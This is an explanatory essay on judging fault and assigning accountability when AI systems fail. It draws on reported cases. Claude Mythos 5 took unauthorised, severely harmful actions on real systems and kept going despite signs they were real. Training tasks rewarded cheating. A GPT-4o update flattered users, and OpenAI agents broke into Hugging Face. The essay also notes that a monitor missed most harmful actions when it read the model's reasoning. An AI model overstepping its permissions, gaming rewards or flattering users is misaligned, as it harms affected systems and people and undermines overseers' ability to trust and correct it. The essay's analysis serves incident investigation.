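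The new diagnosis was based on experiments as well as a closer reading. Researchers returned to particular points in the records, changed the evidence the model saw, and let it continue. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried them most, hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An older model, Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often when they added clues that it had no authorisation.

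One of Anthropic's monitoring tools had the same weakness as the July diagnosis. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Incident investigators should examine a model's actions separately from its explanation of them.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour and may not have treated every model identically, so the exact percentages mean little outside the experiment. The models also correctly believed that this environment was fake. Still, the gap is large and hard to explain except by differences between the models.

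### Why one cause does not cancel the other

The incidents resemble the earlier example in which the harm required two training stages. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been sealed. Even with the connection open, a model that stopped at the first clear signs of a real system would have done much less harm. Someone could cite the open connection to defend the training teams, or the model's failure to stop to defend the people who built the environments. They would be right about the facts in either case, but would not have shown that the team they were defending had nothing to correct.

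A separate incident makes it harder to attribute everything to the misconfiguration. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, for which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to The Record, the institute accepted that its design choices had enabled the conduct "to some degree", but it had not expected behaviour of that kind or severity. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder examples, some from staff's everyday use of the models. In one example, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

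Some outside accounts did not reflect the revision. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which covered the September assessment, still stressed the faulty environment and said the cause was not a model deciding to break out. This is accurate about how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why they carried on once they were there.

### Looking for the cause in training

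Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild versions occurred during Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, such as reasoning that a shortcut was technically within the rules. If training had rewarded this habit, it should have become more common, but the share of training episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end.

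One decision did seem to matter: Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained with a few tasks designed to teach the model its limits, such as an impossible task in which it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Staff had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and little evidence that they helped. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. It had done slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake made with imperfect information.

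A later experiment shows how this could have appeared in a stage score. Researchers resumed Mythos 5's reinforcement learning from a checkpoint halfway through, using more of the special tasks. They then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Halfway through reinforcement learning | About 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | About 4.1 |
| Continued with more of the special tasks | About 2.8 |

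The second half of reinforcement learning, treated as a stage, improved the model by about 1.1 points, which would give a manager no reason to question the people who designed it. But the released model is about 1.3 points worse than the version that had more of the special tasks. This difference overstates the effect of the original decision, because the later set of tasks was broader than the one Anthropic had left out. Even so, only this comparison would give the manager reason to question the people who chose what to train on.

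Problems with the other training tasks began earlier. By spring 2026, Anthropic's teams were producing tasks faster than anyone could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company stopped changing its tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Such flaws can reward a model for cheating, so the company suspects that the ones it failed to remove contributed to the incidents.

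The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Anthropic trained a version of another model to cheat more and put it in a simulated attack scenario based on an incident at OpenAI. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and none of the eight ordinary models did. So flawed tasks can produce dangerous behaviour. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight, so the result is no evidence that the same flaws explain what it did in the real incidents.

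Whatever the origin of the behaviour, pre-release tests should have had a chance of catching it, and they didn't. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Adding one might have changed which version the company released or how carefully it supervised the model.

### An agreeable model and the decision to launch it

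OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was mainly a failure of training and release. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. It published a fuller explanation within days, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

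OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately and then combines them. This update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, among others. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

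An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 4 points above a flattering one. The thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 3 points, and another change favours it by 2. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, by 1 point or 2. With both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and reinforcement learning begins to make flattery more likely. Engineers testing each change separately would have missed this reversal, but they could have found it by testing the combined version and then removing one change at a time.

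OpenAI tested the combined version. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the things it measures in A/B tests. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval makes a model more flattering, which then improves its feedback in the A/B test. The A/B result was therefore weak evidence that the new reward was safe.

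The most useful warning came from the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model before launch. Some of them felt that this one was "slightly off", but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

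OpenAI then had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease, and it chose to launch. It has since called this "the wrong call". It had ordinary alternatives. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, to test for sycophancy, and to consider trials with volunteers before a launch.

A stage score would probably have correctly traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but it would not have separated the thumbs signal from the rest of the reward. Based on that score, the manager would have gone to the training team and might have completely overlooked the people who designed the launch tests and those who approved the launch.

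OpenAI first cited a cause in training and then added the tests and the launch decision, while Anthropic first cited the test environment and later added its models' conduct. Both companies' first accounts were incomplete, so a manager who receives an early explanation should treat it as provisional and make sure that nobody deletes the records that could change it.

### Who made the decisions

| Case | What a stage score might point to | Decisions it would not show | Who made them, where known |
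|---|---|---|---|
| Claude server bugs, 2025 | The stage that most affected the text of a bad answer | Changing how work was spread among servers, removing the workaround, relying on insensitive tests | Anthropic's engineers; the compiler has its own team |
| Claude Code, 2026 | The stage that made Opus 4.7 wordy | Lowering the reasoning effort, releasing the deletion bug, asking for short answers | Anthropic, without naming a team |
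| Cybersecurity incidents, 2026 | Reinforcement learning, possibly as an improvement | Leaving the connection open, telling the models they were offline, leaving out the special tasks, not testing mixed signals | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic wrote the prompt, chose the version and designed its pre-release tests |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Testing for launch without measuring sycophancy, trusting user data over testers, launching | OpenAI, without naming a team |

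The last column has little detail because nearly all of this information comes from the companies' own accounts. They write "we", so a customer knows whom to complain to, but an investigator learns very little about who had the authority to decide. They do this partly because of an engineering custom called the blameless postmortem, in which staff describe a failure without accusing individuals so that people will report mistakes honestly. In July, Anthropic cited this custom when it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible attitude to repairs, but it doesn't establish how much Irregular contributed. Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

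The parts of these accounts that reflect badly on Anthropic deserve more trust than the rest, because self-interest is unlikely to explain them. Its September assessment was less flattering to the company than its July report, and Anthropic called its own choice of model version a mistake. It also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to records and staff, but that agreement alone does not confirm Anthropic's account.

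In the April 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", but it had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort after its own tests showed slightly worse results at the lower setting. The statement is defensible, because the model itself was unchanged, a message in the product explained the new setting, and users could switch back. But a customer whose code got worse in March may not care whether the company had changed the model or the setting. An investigator who accepted the denial at face value could also miss that, of the three changes, this was the one Anthropic made knowing it would reduce quality somewhat.

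## Judging whether a person was at fault

Judging whether a person was at fault takes more than finding out what they caused and what they knew. Anthropic, for example, knowingly lowered Claude Code's quality a little, but that doesn't by itself put anyone at fault.

### The conditions for fault

Porter and colleagues assign moral blame in two steps. We can ask someone to justify an outcome if they helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. We can blame them only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. For decisions about training, it helps to treat having a workable alternative as a separate condition, which makes four conditions beyond causation.

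| Condition | Question about the fine-tuning engineer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Did she know, or should she have known, that the run might produce dangerous advice? | Messages, test reports, research published by that date |
| Control | Could she change the examples, or delay or stop the run? | Access rights, job description, earlier runs that someone stopped |
| Workable alternative | Could she have done something else that would probably have helped, at a cost she could fairly bear? | Deadlines, reporting channels, the fate of earlier complaints |
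| Standard | Did she do less than her job or ordinary care required? | Written procedures, training, the practice of other engineers |

Foresight requires foreseeing only the kind of harm. It is enough if a competent engineer would have expected answers without warnings to mislead some customers about their medicines, even if nobody predicted a question about paracetamol and a cold remedy.

The standard is often the hardest condition to settle. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers in aviation or medical devices can follow established safety standards, but there is little agreement on good practice in machine learning. An investigator may have to rely instead on the developer's own procedures and on what similar teams were doing at the time. Ryan and colleagues add that an engineer who can show that she worked carefully is better protected from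 unfair blame.

The person must also have been able to meet the standard. Porter and colleagues say that a role should be clearly described, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Suppose a manager tells the engineer to check every conversation, which would take three weeks, and also to start the run in two days. If she misses the bad examples, the fault is more likely to lie in the manager's instructions.

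### Honest errors, risky habits and recklessness

Safety researchers have developed a simple check on whether someone fell below the standard. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommends first asking whether the person intended harm, whether they were under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and whether they knowingly broke a workable safety rule. If the answers don't settle the matter, the investigator applies the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston. The investigator asks whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have done the same, given the same information and working conditions. If the colleague probably would have, blaming the individual achieves little and may hide a problem in the organisation.

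The test is part of what Reason calls a just culture, in which people can report mistakes without fear but know that some conduct is unacceptable. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who popularised the idea in American healthcare, distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

| Conduct | Example in fine-tuning | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The engineer loads last month's file because the two names are almost identical | Support her and change the file names |
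| Risky habit | She skips a check because it has never found anything and nobody else does it | Coach her and find out why the habit spread |
| Recklessness | She knows that a safety test has failed and starts the run anyway | Discipline her |

The categories depend on how the person acted, not on the damage that followed. Loading the wrong file can be an honest error even if it ruins a product, and ignoring a failed test is reckless even if the chatbot turns out to be safe.

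The substitution test resembles the earlier comparison in which another competent team redid the fine-tuning and the rate of unsafe advice hardly changed. But the substitution test is used to judge people's conduct rather than the chatbot's behaviour. The other team might have got the same result by being equally careless.

Comparing an engineer with her colleagues can hide a bad habit that the whole team shares. If nobody on the team reads the example conversations, any colleague would have skipped them too, so she appears blameless. The investigator should therefore also ask what a competent engineer from outside the team would have done. If her colleagues would have skipped the check but the outsider would have done it, the engineer has picked up a poor local practice. She may still bear some fault, but whoever let the practice develop probably bears more.

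### The engineer's case, with one fact changed

Suppose the pharmacy engineer received 15,000 example conversations. The developer's checklist required her to remove duplicates and check 100 randomly chosen conversations for spam and abuse. A pharmacist working for the product team had already approved the medical content. She did everything on the list. Three of the 100 conversations were about medicines, and the answers in all three were short and plausible.

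She could have delayed the run, so she had some control, but she had no particular reason to expect harm. The checklist didn't require her to judge medical advice, and a comparable colleague would very likely have started the run too. On these facts, she was not at fault. The investigator should next consider whether the pharmacist or whoever wrote the guideline was at fault.

The rows below change one fact at a time. In every row, the engineer trains the chatbot on the same data in the same way, so the stage effect is always 10 percentage points.

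| Changed fact | Verdict on the engineer | Who else to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, she saw a test in which a trial version approved dangerous combinations of medicines, and she deleted the result | Seriously at fault | Whoever let one person hold the only copy |
| A colleague saw the test and hid the result from her | Not at fault | The colleague |
| She reported the result, and her manager told her to go ahead | Probably not at fault | The manager |
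| She didn't read the 100 conversations, because nobody on the team ever did | A risky habit | The team's manager |

Deleting the test result changes the verdict because she could now foresee the harm and could have prevented it by forwarding a file. No competent colleague would have deleted it, so she fails the substitution test. She also kept the result from the pharmacist, the product team and the release manager, any of whom might have stopped the launch.

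Her responsibility also depends on when she deleted the result. If she deleted it before training, she helped cause all the unsafe advice that followed. If the test took place after launch, she is responsible only for prolonging the problem, because the chatbot was already giving bad advice.

In the last row, she broke a rule, but following it would probably have made no difference, because the three conversations about medicines would have looked acceptable to her. Her manager can reasonably ask her to do the check in future without claiming that she caused the bad advice the customer received.

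If the engineer's manager told her to go ahead, whether she was at fault depends on how bad the test result was. An engineer who has reported a moderate risk to someone with the authority to accept it has normally done her job. If she had good reason to think that customers would die, reporting the risk once and then starting the run would not be enough.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

An investigator already knows the outcome, and this affects their judgement of what someone could have foreseen. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some readers nothing about the result and told the others that one of the four had happened. All of them estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Readers who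 didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told the British had won gave it about 57%.

Knowing the result also changed which facts people considered relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and the bias remained. So a manager is unlikely to succeed in forgetting the bad advice the customer received before judging the engineer.

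Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found a related problem in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and increase his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Students judged the doctor's thinking better when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the patient had died, although both versions gave them all the information the doctor had. When asked, most students said outcomes should not affect such judgements, but outcomes still affected their own.

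Hindsight bias makes the harm seem more predictable than it was, whereas outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when the reader knows exactly what the risk was.

Attribution scores could strengthen both effects. Neither experiment involved such scores, so this is a prediction from their results. An attribution method works backwards from the unsafe answer, and might give the manager a ranked list of the 20 training conversations that contributed most to it. Reading that list, he will find it hard to believe that anyone could have missed the problem, even though the engineer had 15,000 conversations in no particular order.

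The score also measures how much harm resulted, which partly depends on luck. Suppose another team had later added safety training that suppressed most of the dangerous advice, so that fine-tuning added only 1 percentage point. The engineer would have done the same work, but a manager who took the score as a measure of carelessness would judge her to be a tenth as careless.

One remedy is to run the substitution test with people who don't know what happened. The investigator could give ten other engineers the original checklist, the same 100 conversations and the same amount of time, mix the case with several runs that went well, and ask what they would do. If eight of them would start the run, it is hard to argue that the engineer under review should have stopped. The ten will probably be more careful than they are on a normal working day, so a decision that matches theirs counts more in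 her favour than a different decision counts against her.

If an investigator doesn't know what information a person had, a disaster is some evidence that the person overlooked something. That is a reason to find out what information they had. Once the investigator knows, the outcome should carry no further weight.

### The moral crumple zone

Even an investigator who avoids these biases may blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

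Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have kept the reactor cool, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that helped start the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

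Not every failure follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that there were months of inquiries before the accidents became widely known. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident. A company that has just received an attribution result should therefore be slow to blame anyone.

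### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a hard test of Elish's idea, because the safety driver had clearly done something wrong. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.)

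The driver's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time to avoid hitting her. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

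It also found serious problems at Uber:

- The automated system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- When a crash had become unavoidable, the system was designed not to brake hard to reduce the impact. It left that to the driver.
- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
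- About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one.
- Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their growing inattention contributed to the crash. The NTSB does not assign fault, so its finding of "probable cause" is not a verdict on who was to blame.

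The four conditions count against the driver. She could foresee the danger of not watching the road, she could have put the phone away, and company rules prohibited using it. The substitution test is less clear. Research on automation consistently finds that people are bad at watching for rare failures, and she had completed the route 73 times. Many comparable drivers would have let their attention drift, but that doesn't excuse streaming a show. Still, she wasn't the only driver who used a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, although it seldom checked. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

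Her lawyers disputed part of this account. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports their claim that she was looking at a staff messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, she was still not watching the road, but the distraction came partly from her work. An investigator would then have to ask whether Uber expected drivers to read messages while the vehicle was moving.

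Uber's managers also had reason to foresee the harm, since 18 drivers had already broken the rule. The managers controlled staffing and cameras. Uber had used two-person crews until a few months before the crash, so it knew this alternative was workable. After the crash, it restored the second crew member and installed a system that warns drivers who look away, but these later improvements don't prove an earlier fault, because hindsight makes a remedy look obvious. The case for faulting Uber for switching off Volvo's braking is weaker, because both companies had believed that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and solving that problem later took engineering work.

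Judging whether particular people were at fault is harder than judging the company. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also acted as safety manager without experience in safety management. By Porter and colleagues' criteria, the safety role was badly assigned, and the fault may lie with whoever assigned it. Ryan and colleagues treat Uber as a single actor because public records don't identify the individuals. They also suggest that the unit's poor risk analysis may not have been fully voluntary, given the pressure to deliver and fears for the organisation's survival. That pressure could excuse a junior engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a weak excuse for the managers who passed it on.

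Only the driver faced prosecution. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision about charges to Sheila Polk, another county's attorney. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without explaining why. She also warned that the video of the collision probably gave a false impression, and asked for an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen that night. The video made the road look very dark, but NTSB investigators who visited at night found that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough. The recording made the driver look less at fault than she was, so reconstructing what someone could have known won't always help the accused.

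Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan and colleagues list the NTSB's findings and mark Uber's liability for each of its own failures as "not tested".

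Elish's concept fits this case only in part. The driver had more control than the word "limited" suggests, and her conduct justified some blame. But Porter and colleagues note that a crumple zone can be unfair even when the operator is at fault, if the operator takes blame that others should share. That describes the Tempe case well. Even if the driver's conviction was fair, it can still be wrong that no court ever examined the company's decisions.

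### Unauthorised changes to Grok

The same question came up in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok twice behaved strangely because of a change to its system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. Nobody had retrained the model, so no training stage caused the behaviour.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change.

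In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change violated company policy and bypassed the usual review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, set up round-the-clock monitoring and add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review.

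If xAI's account is right, whoever made the May change was at fault. They knew or should have known that a review was required, could easily have asked for one, and changed what a public chatbot told its users about a sensitive subject. A colleague in the same position would not have done this. The employee who made the February change is harder to judge, because Babuschkin didn't say whether any rule required approval. If there was no such rule, the change might have been a well-meant mistake by someone new to the company.

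But when xAI promised new checks, it also admitted that one person had been able to get around the old ones. By May, it had already seen an employee change the prompt without approval. Whoever was responsible for the process therefore had a warning, probably had the authority to act on it, and had an easy alternative, which was to make the software reject any change that a second person hadn't approved. These facts suggest that person was also at fault, unless they had asked for this safeguard and someone else had refused it.

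xAI did not name the employee responsible for the May change or publish its investigation, so outsiders can't check whether the change was really unauthorised. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This time xAI blamed a code update that had brought outdated instructions back into use, and did not describe it as unauthorised. The company's control over Grok's instructions was evidently weak even without a disobedient employee.

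### When the individual is to blame

Concern about scapegoating should not excuse someone who sabotages a model, hides a test result or knowingly skips a required check, however many other people worked on the system. James Reason thought a blame-free organisation was neither feasible nor desirable, because employees would see colleagues get away with reckless behaviour and lose trust in the rules.

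Thompson did not think that the problem of many hands excused anyone. He rejected the common defence among officials that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. A person who helps to carry out a wrongful policy has taken part in it, even if someone else would have taken their place. He also did not accept ignorance as an excuse when an official should have known better.

This is consistent with the substitution test, under which a person is excused if a conscientious colleague would have done the same without seeing anything wrong. Suppose the pharmacy engineer deletes the test result and argues that her manager would have launched the chatbot anyway. She might be right, and the deletion might then have made less difference. It still wouldn't be acceptable, because a conscientious colleague would have reported the result and left the decision to the manager.

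Concealing a result is also worse when many people are involved. Each person who needed the result makes a reasonable decision based on false information, so one dishonest act can defeat several honest checks. This makes the person who hid the result more at fault and the others less.

Sabotage is wrong even when it fails. If a labeller deliberately added dangerous medical advice to the data, the developer would be right to end the contract, even if a filter had caught the advice before training.

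Accusing someone of deliberate wrongdoing is serious and needs direct evidence. A high score for a group of harmful examples doesn't show that anyone put them there on purpose, and a test result may be missing because an automatic clean-up program deleted it. Before accusing an engineer of concealing a test result by deleting its file, an investigator should establish that she opened the file, that she understood what it showed, and that the deletion came from her account and was deliberate.

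## Assigning accountability inside the developer

Most of the people who worked on the pharmacy chatbot may not be at fault, but the pharmacy chain still needs an explanation and someone still has to repair the chatbot. The developer should set a rule for who is accountable before a failure happens, because afterwards everyone involved will prefer whichever rule spares them.

### Five possible rules

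| Who answers | Fairness | What the rule encourages | Duties that nobody holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that ran the stage | Fair only if the team chose what went into the stage | Checking incoming data, but also keeping fewer records | Writing guidelines, designing tests, approving the launch |
| The decision owner of each upstream choice | Usually fair, because it follows control | Careful decisions, but also avoiding ownership | Choices that nobody made, and combinations of choices |
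| The executive who approved the release | Fair only if staff passed on what they knew | Asking for better tests, or preferring not to know | Failures before release, and changes after it |
| The company as a whole | Fair to customers, but it treats careful and careless staff alike | Spending on safety, but little change by individuals | Each internal repair |
| Everyone, in proportion to their stage's score | Unfair, because a score doesn't measure conduct | Moving risky work into other teams' stages | Anything that changes no parameters |

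Holding the team that ran a training stage accountable is quick, and that team usually has the logs, but it may not be at fault. When another competent team redid the pharmacy chatbot's fine-tuning, the rate of unsafe advice fell by only 0.5 percentage points out of 12. Blaming the original team would make it answer for a guideline the product team wrote, and would give the product team no reason to write the next one differently.

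Holding the owner of each decision accountable is fairer, but it doesn't cover everything. Each change in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had looked beneficial by itself before release. If each owner had answered only for their own change, nobody would have answered for the combination. Omissions are a similar problem, since a missing test often has no owner if nobody decided against running it.

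A developer can hold the executive who approves a release accountable for gaps of this kind, but only if there is a release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Under a rule that covers only releases, no executive would have been accountable for it.

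Dividing blame by attribution score is less objective than it looks. The fine-tuning team could lower its score by handing the risky examples to the reinforcement learning team, without making the chatbot any less dangerous. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that, with Shapley values, a team can even get more blame for compensating for another team's mistake.

The best default is probably to hold the owner of each decision accountable for it. Whoever approves a launch, a training run or a test should also answer for any choice in it that has no owner, which gives them a reason to look for missing owners before signing. The developer as a whole should answer to outsiders, so that the pharmacy chain doesn't have to find out who wrote the guideline.

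### Explaining, repairing and being sanctioned

Answering for a failure can mean explaining it, repairing it, or accepting a sanction such as a warning or dismissal. In the pharmacy case, these could easily fall to different people. The fine-tuning engineer can best explain what happened during the run. The product team has to correct the guideline, and the labelling firm has to rewrite the conversations. If labellers had complained about the missing warnings and a product manager had ignored the complaints, that manager might be the only person who deserved a sanction, and only if the manager met the conditions for fault.

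Combining explanation, repair and punishment causes trouble. An engineer who thinks that explaining the failure will get them punished will say as little as possible. A team that sees a repair as an admission of guilt will argue about the cause while the chatbot continues to give bad advice. And if the developer dismisses the product manager, the guideline still has to be corrected.

Explanation, repair and sanction also need different deadlines. The developer can demand a first explanation and an urgent repair within days, but a fair decision about a sanction may take weeks. Someone who had no part in the choices under review should make that decision, which rules out the executive who approved the launch.

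### Finding the duties that nobody holds

Ryan and colleagues (2024) describe a method called role-responsibility modelling, which can identify gaps before an accident or explain them afterwards. A group of specialists lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved, what each has to do, and what each produces, such as a dataset or a test result. The group draws these as a diagram, with arrows showing who holds each duty, who uses each product and who is subordinate to whom.

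It then goes through the duties with a set of prompts. A duty may be missing, partly done, assigned to the wrong person, duplicated, badly timed or done incorrectly, or the person who holds it may have too much to do. For each problem, the group works out what harm could follow and who could prevent it.

Ryan and colleagues tried this on a tool they are developing to predict complications in patients with type 2 diabetes. They found that they still had to assign someone to check the software used to build the model. They also found that many of the safeguards they had proposed relied on the doctor to notice a wrong prediction. The tool could therefore add to doctors' workload and get them blamed for mistakes made during development.

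The table applies the method to the pharmacy chatbot, with some invented details.

| Duty | Who holds it | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the labelling guideline | Product team | Done incorrectly: it asks for answers without warnings | Product team adds checks of doses and ingredients |
| Review the medical content | Product team's pharmacist | Partly done: she looked for false statements, not missing warnings | Pharmacist also checks for warnings |
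| Read labellers' complaints | Nobody | Missing | Head of product names someone who must reply within a week |
| Judge medical answers before training | Fine-tuning engineer | Wrong person: she has no medical training | Pharmacist reads a sample and approves it |
| Test advice about medicines | Evaluation team | Badly timed: the test took place after launch | Release manager waits for the result |

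The pharmacist now has two extra tasks, so the group should go through the table again to check that she has time for them. Ryan and colleagues validated the method mainly through expert review, and when they applied it to the Uber crash in Tempe, they already knew what had gone wrong. They also acknowledge that judgements about moral accountability may be highly subjective. A table like this is better for assigning repairs than for deciding who was at fault.

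Other gaps occur between groups that each do their own job properly. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *Governing Ethical Gaps in Distributed AI Development*, consider an AI project divided among a model development group, a testing group and a cybersecurity group. They argue that some duties in the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, apply to the project as a whole but belong to none of the groups. If the system discriminates, the testers can say they didn't build it, and the developers can say their job was only to build a working model.

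They propose that the groups sign a joint accountability agreement with seven components:

- roles, responsibilities and resources
- compliance with laws and regulations
- a shared framework for managing risk
- standards for safety, ethics and performance
- procedures for liability and accountability
- monitoring and audits
- arrangements for ending the work or handing it over

The groups also decide in advance what happens if one of them breaks the agreement. A minor breach might require only a correction, while a serious one could end the partnership or lead to legal action.

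For the chatbot, the product and fine-tuning teams could agree that no run using medical conversations may start until a pharmacist has approved a sample. Swaminathan and Danks argue for such agreements but do not test them, and they acknowledge that the agreements need a high degree of trust and transparency. Each group may also expect the other to perform a shared duty, so the agreement should name one person for each duty.

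### Keeping lessons apart from discipline

Investigators need people to describe their own mistakes, and people who expect punishment have good reason not to. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, deals with this by making prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. Its rules require countries to keep the investigation separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability.

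The United States also has a system for reporting smaller problems. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could penalise them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not penalise the pilot, though it may still find that the pilot broke the rule. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

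Blameless postmortems in software follow the same principle. John Allspaw, then an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, described his company's version in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers who contributed to a failure explain in detail what they did, what they saw and what they expected to happen. Allspaw reasoned that their actions made sense to them at the time, and that unless the company finds out why, another engineer will probably do the same.

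The best-known evidence that openness changes what people report comes from hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork highly tended to have higher rates of detected errors, the opposite of what she had expected. The highest unit's rate was about ten times the lowest's. A second researcher, who didn't know these results, observed the units and interviewed staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

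Edmondson concluded that staff in the well-led units were probably more willing to report and discuss errors, not more likely to make them. The sample was small, and nobody knew how many errors had gone undetected, so the study doesn't show that openness made patients safer. It is still a good reason not to judge AI teams by how many problems they report, because doing so might penalise the teams that are best at finding them.

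Critics object that blameless reviews let people escape accountability. They are partly right, because such reviews usually start by assuming that everyone acted in good faith. This assumption is not evidence, so nobody should later cite the review as proof that they did nothing wrong.

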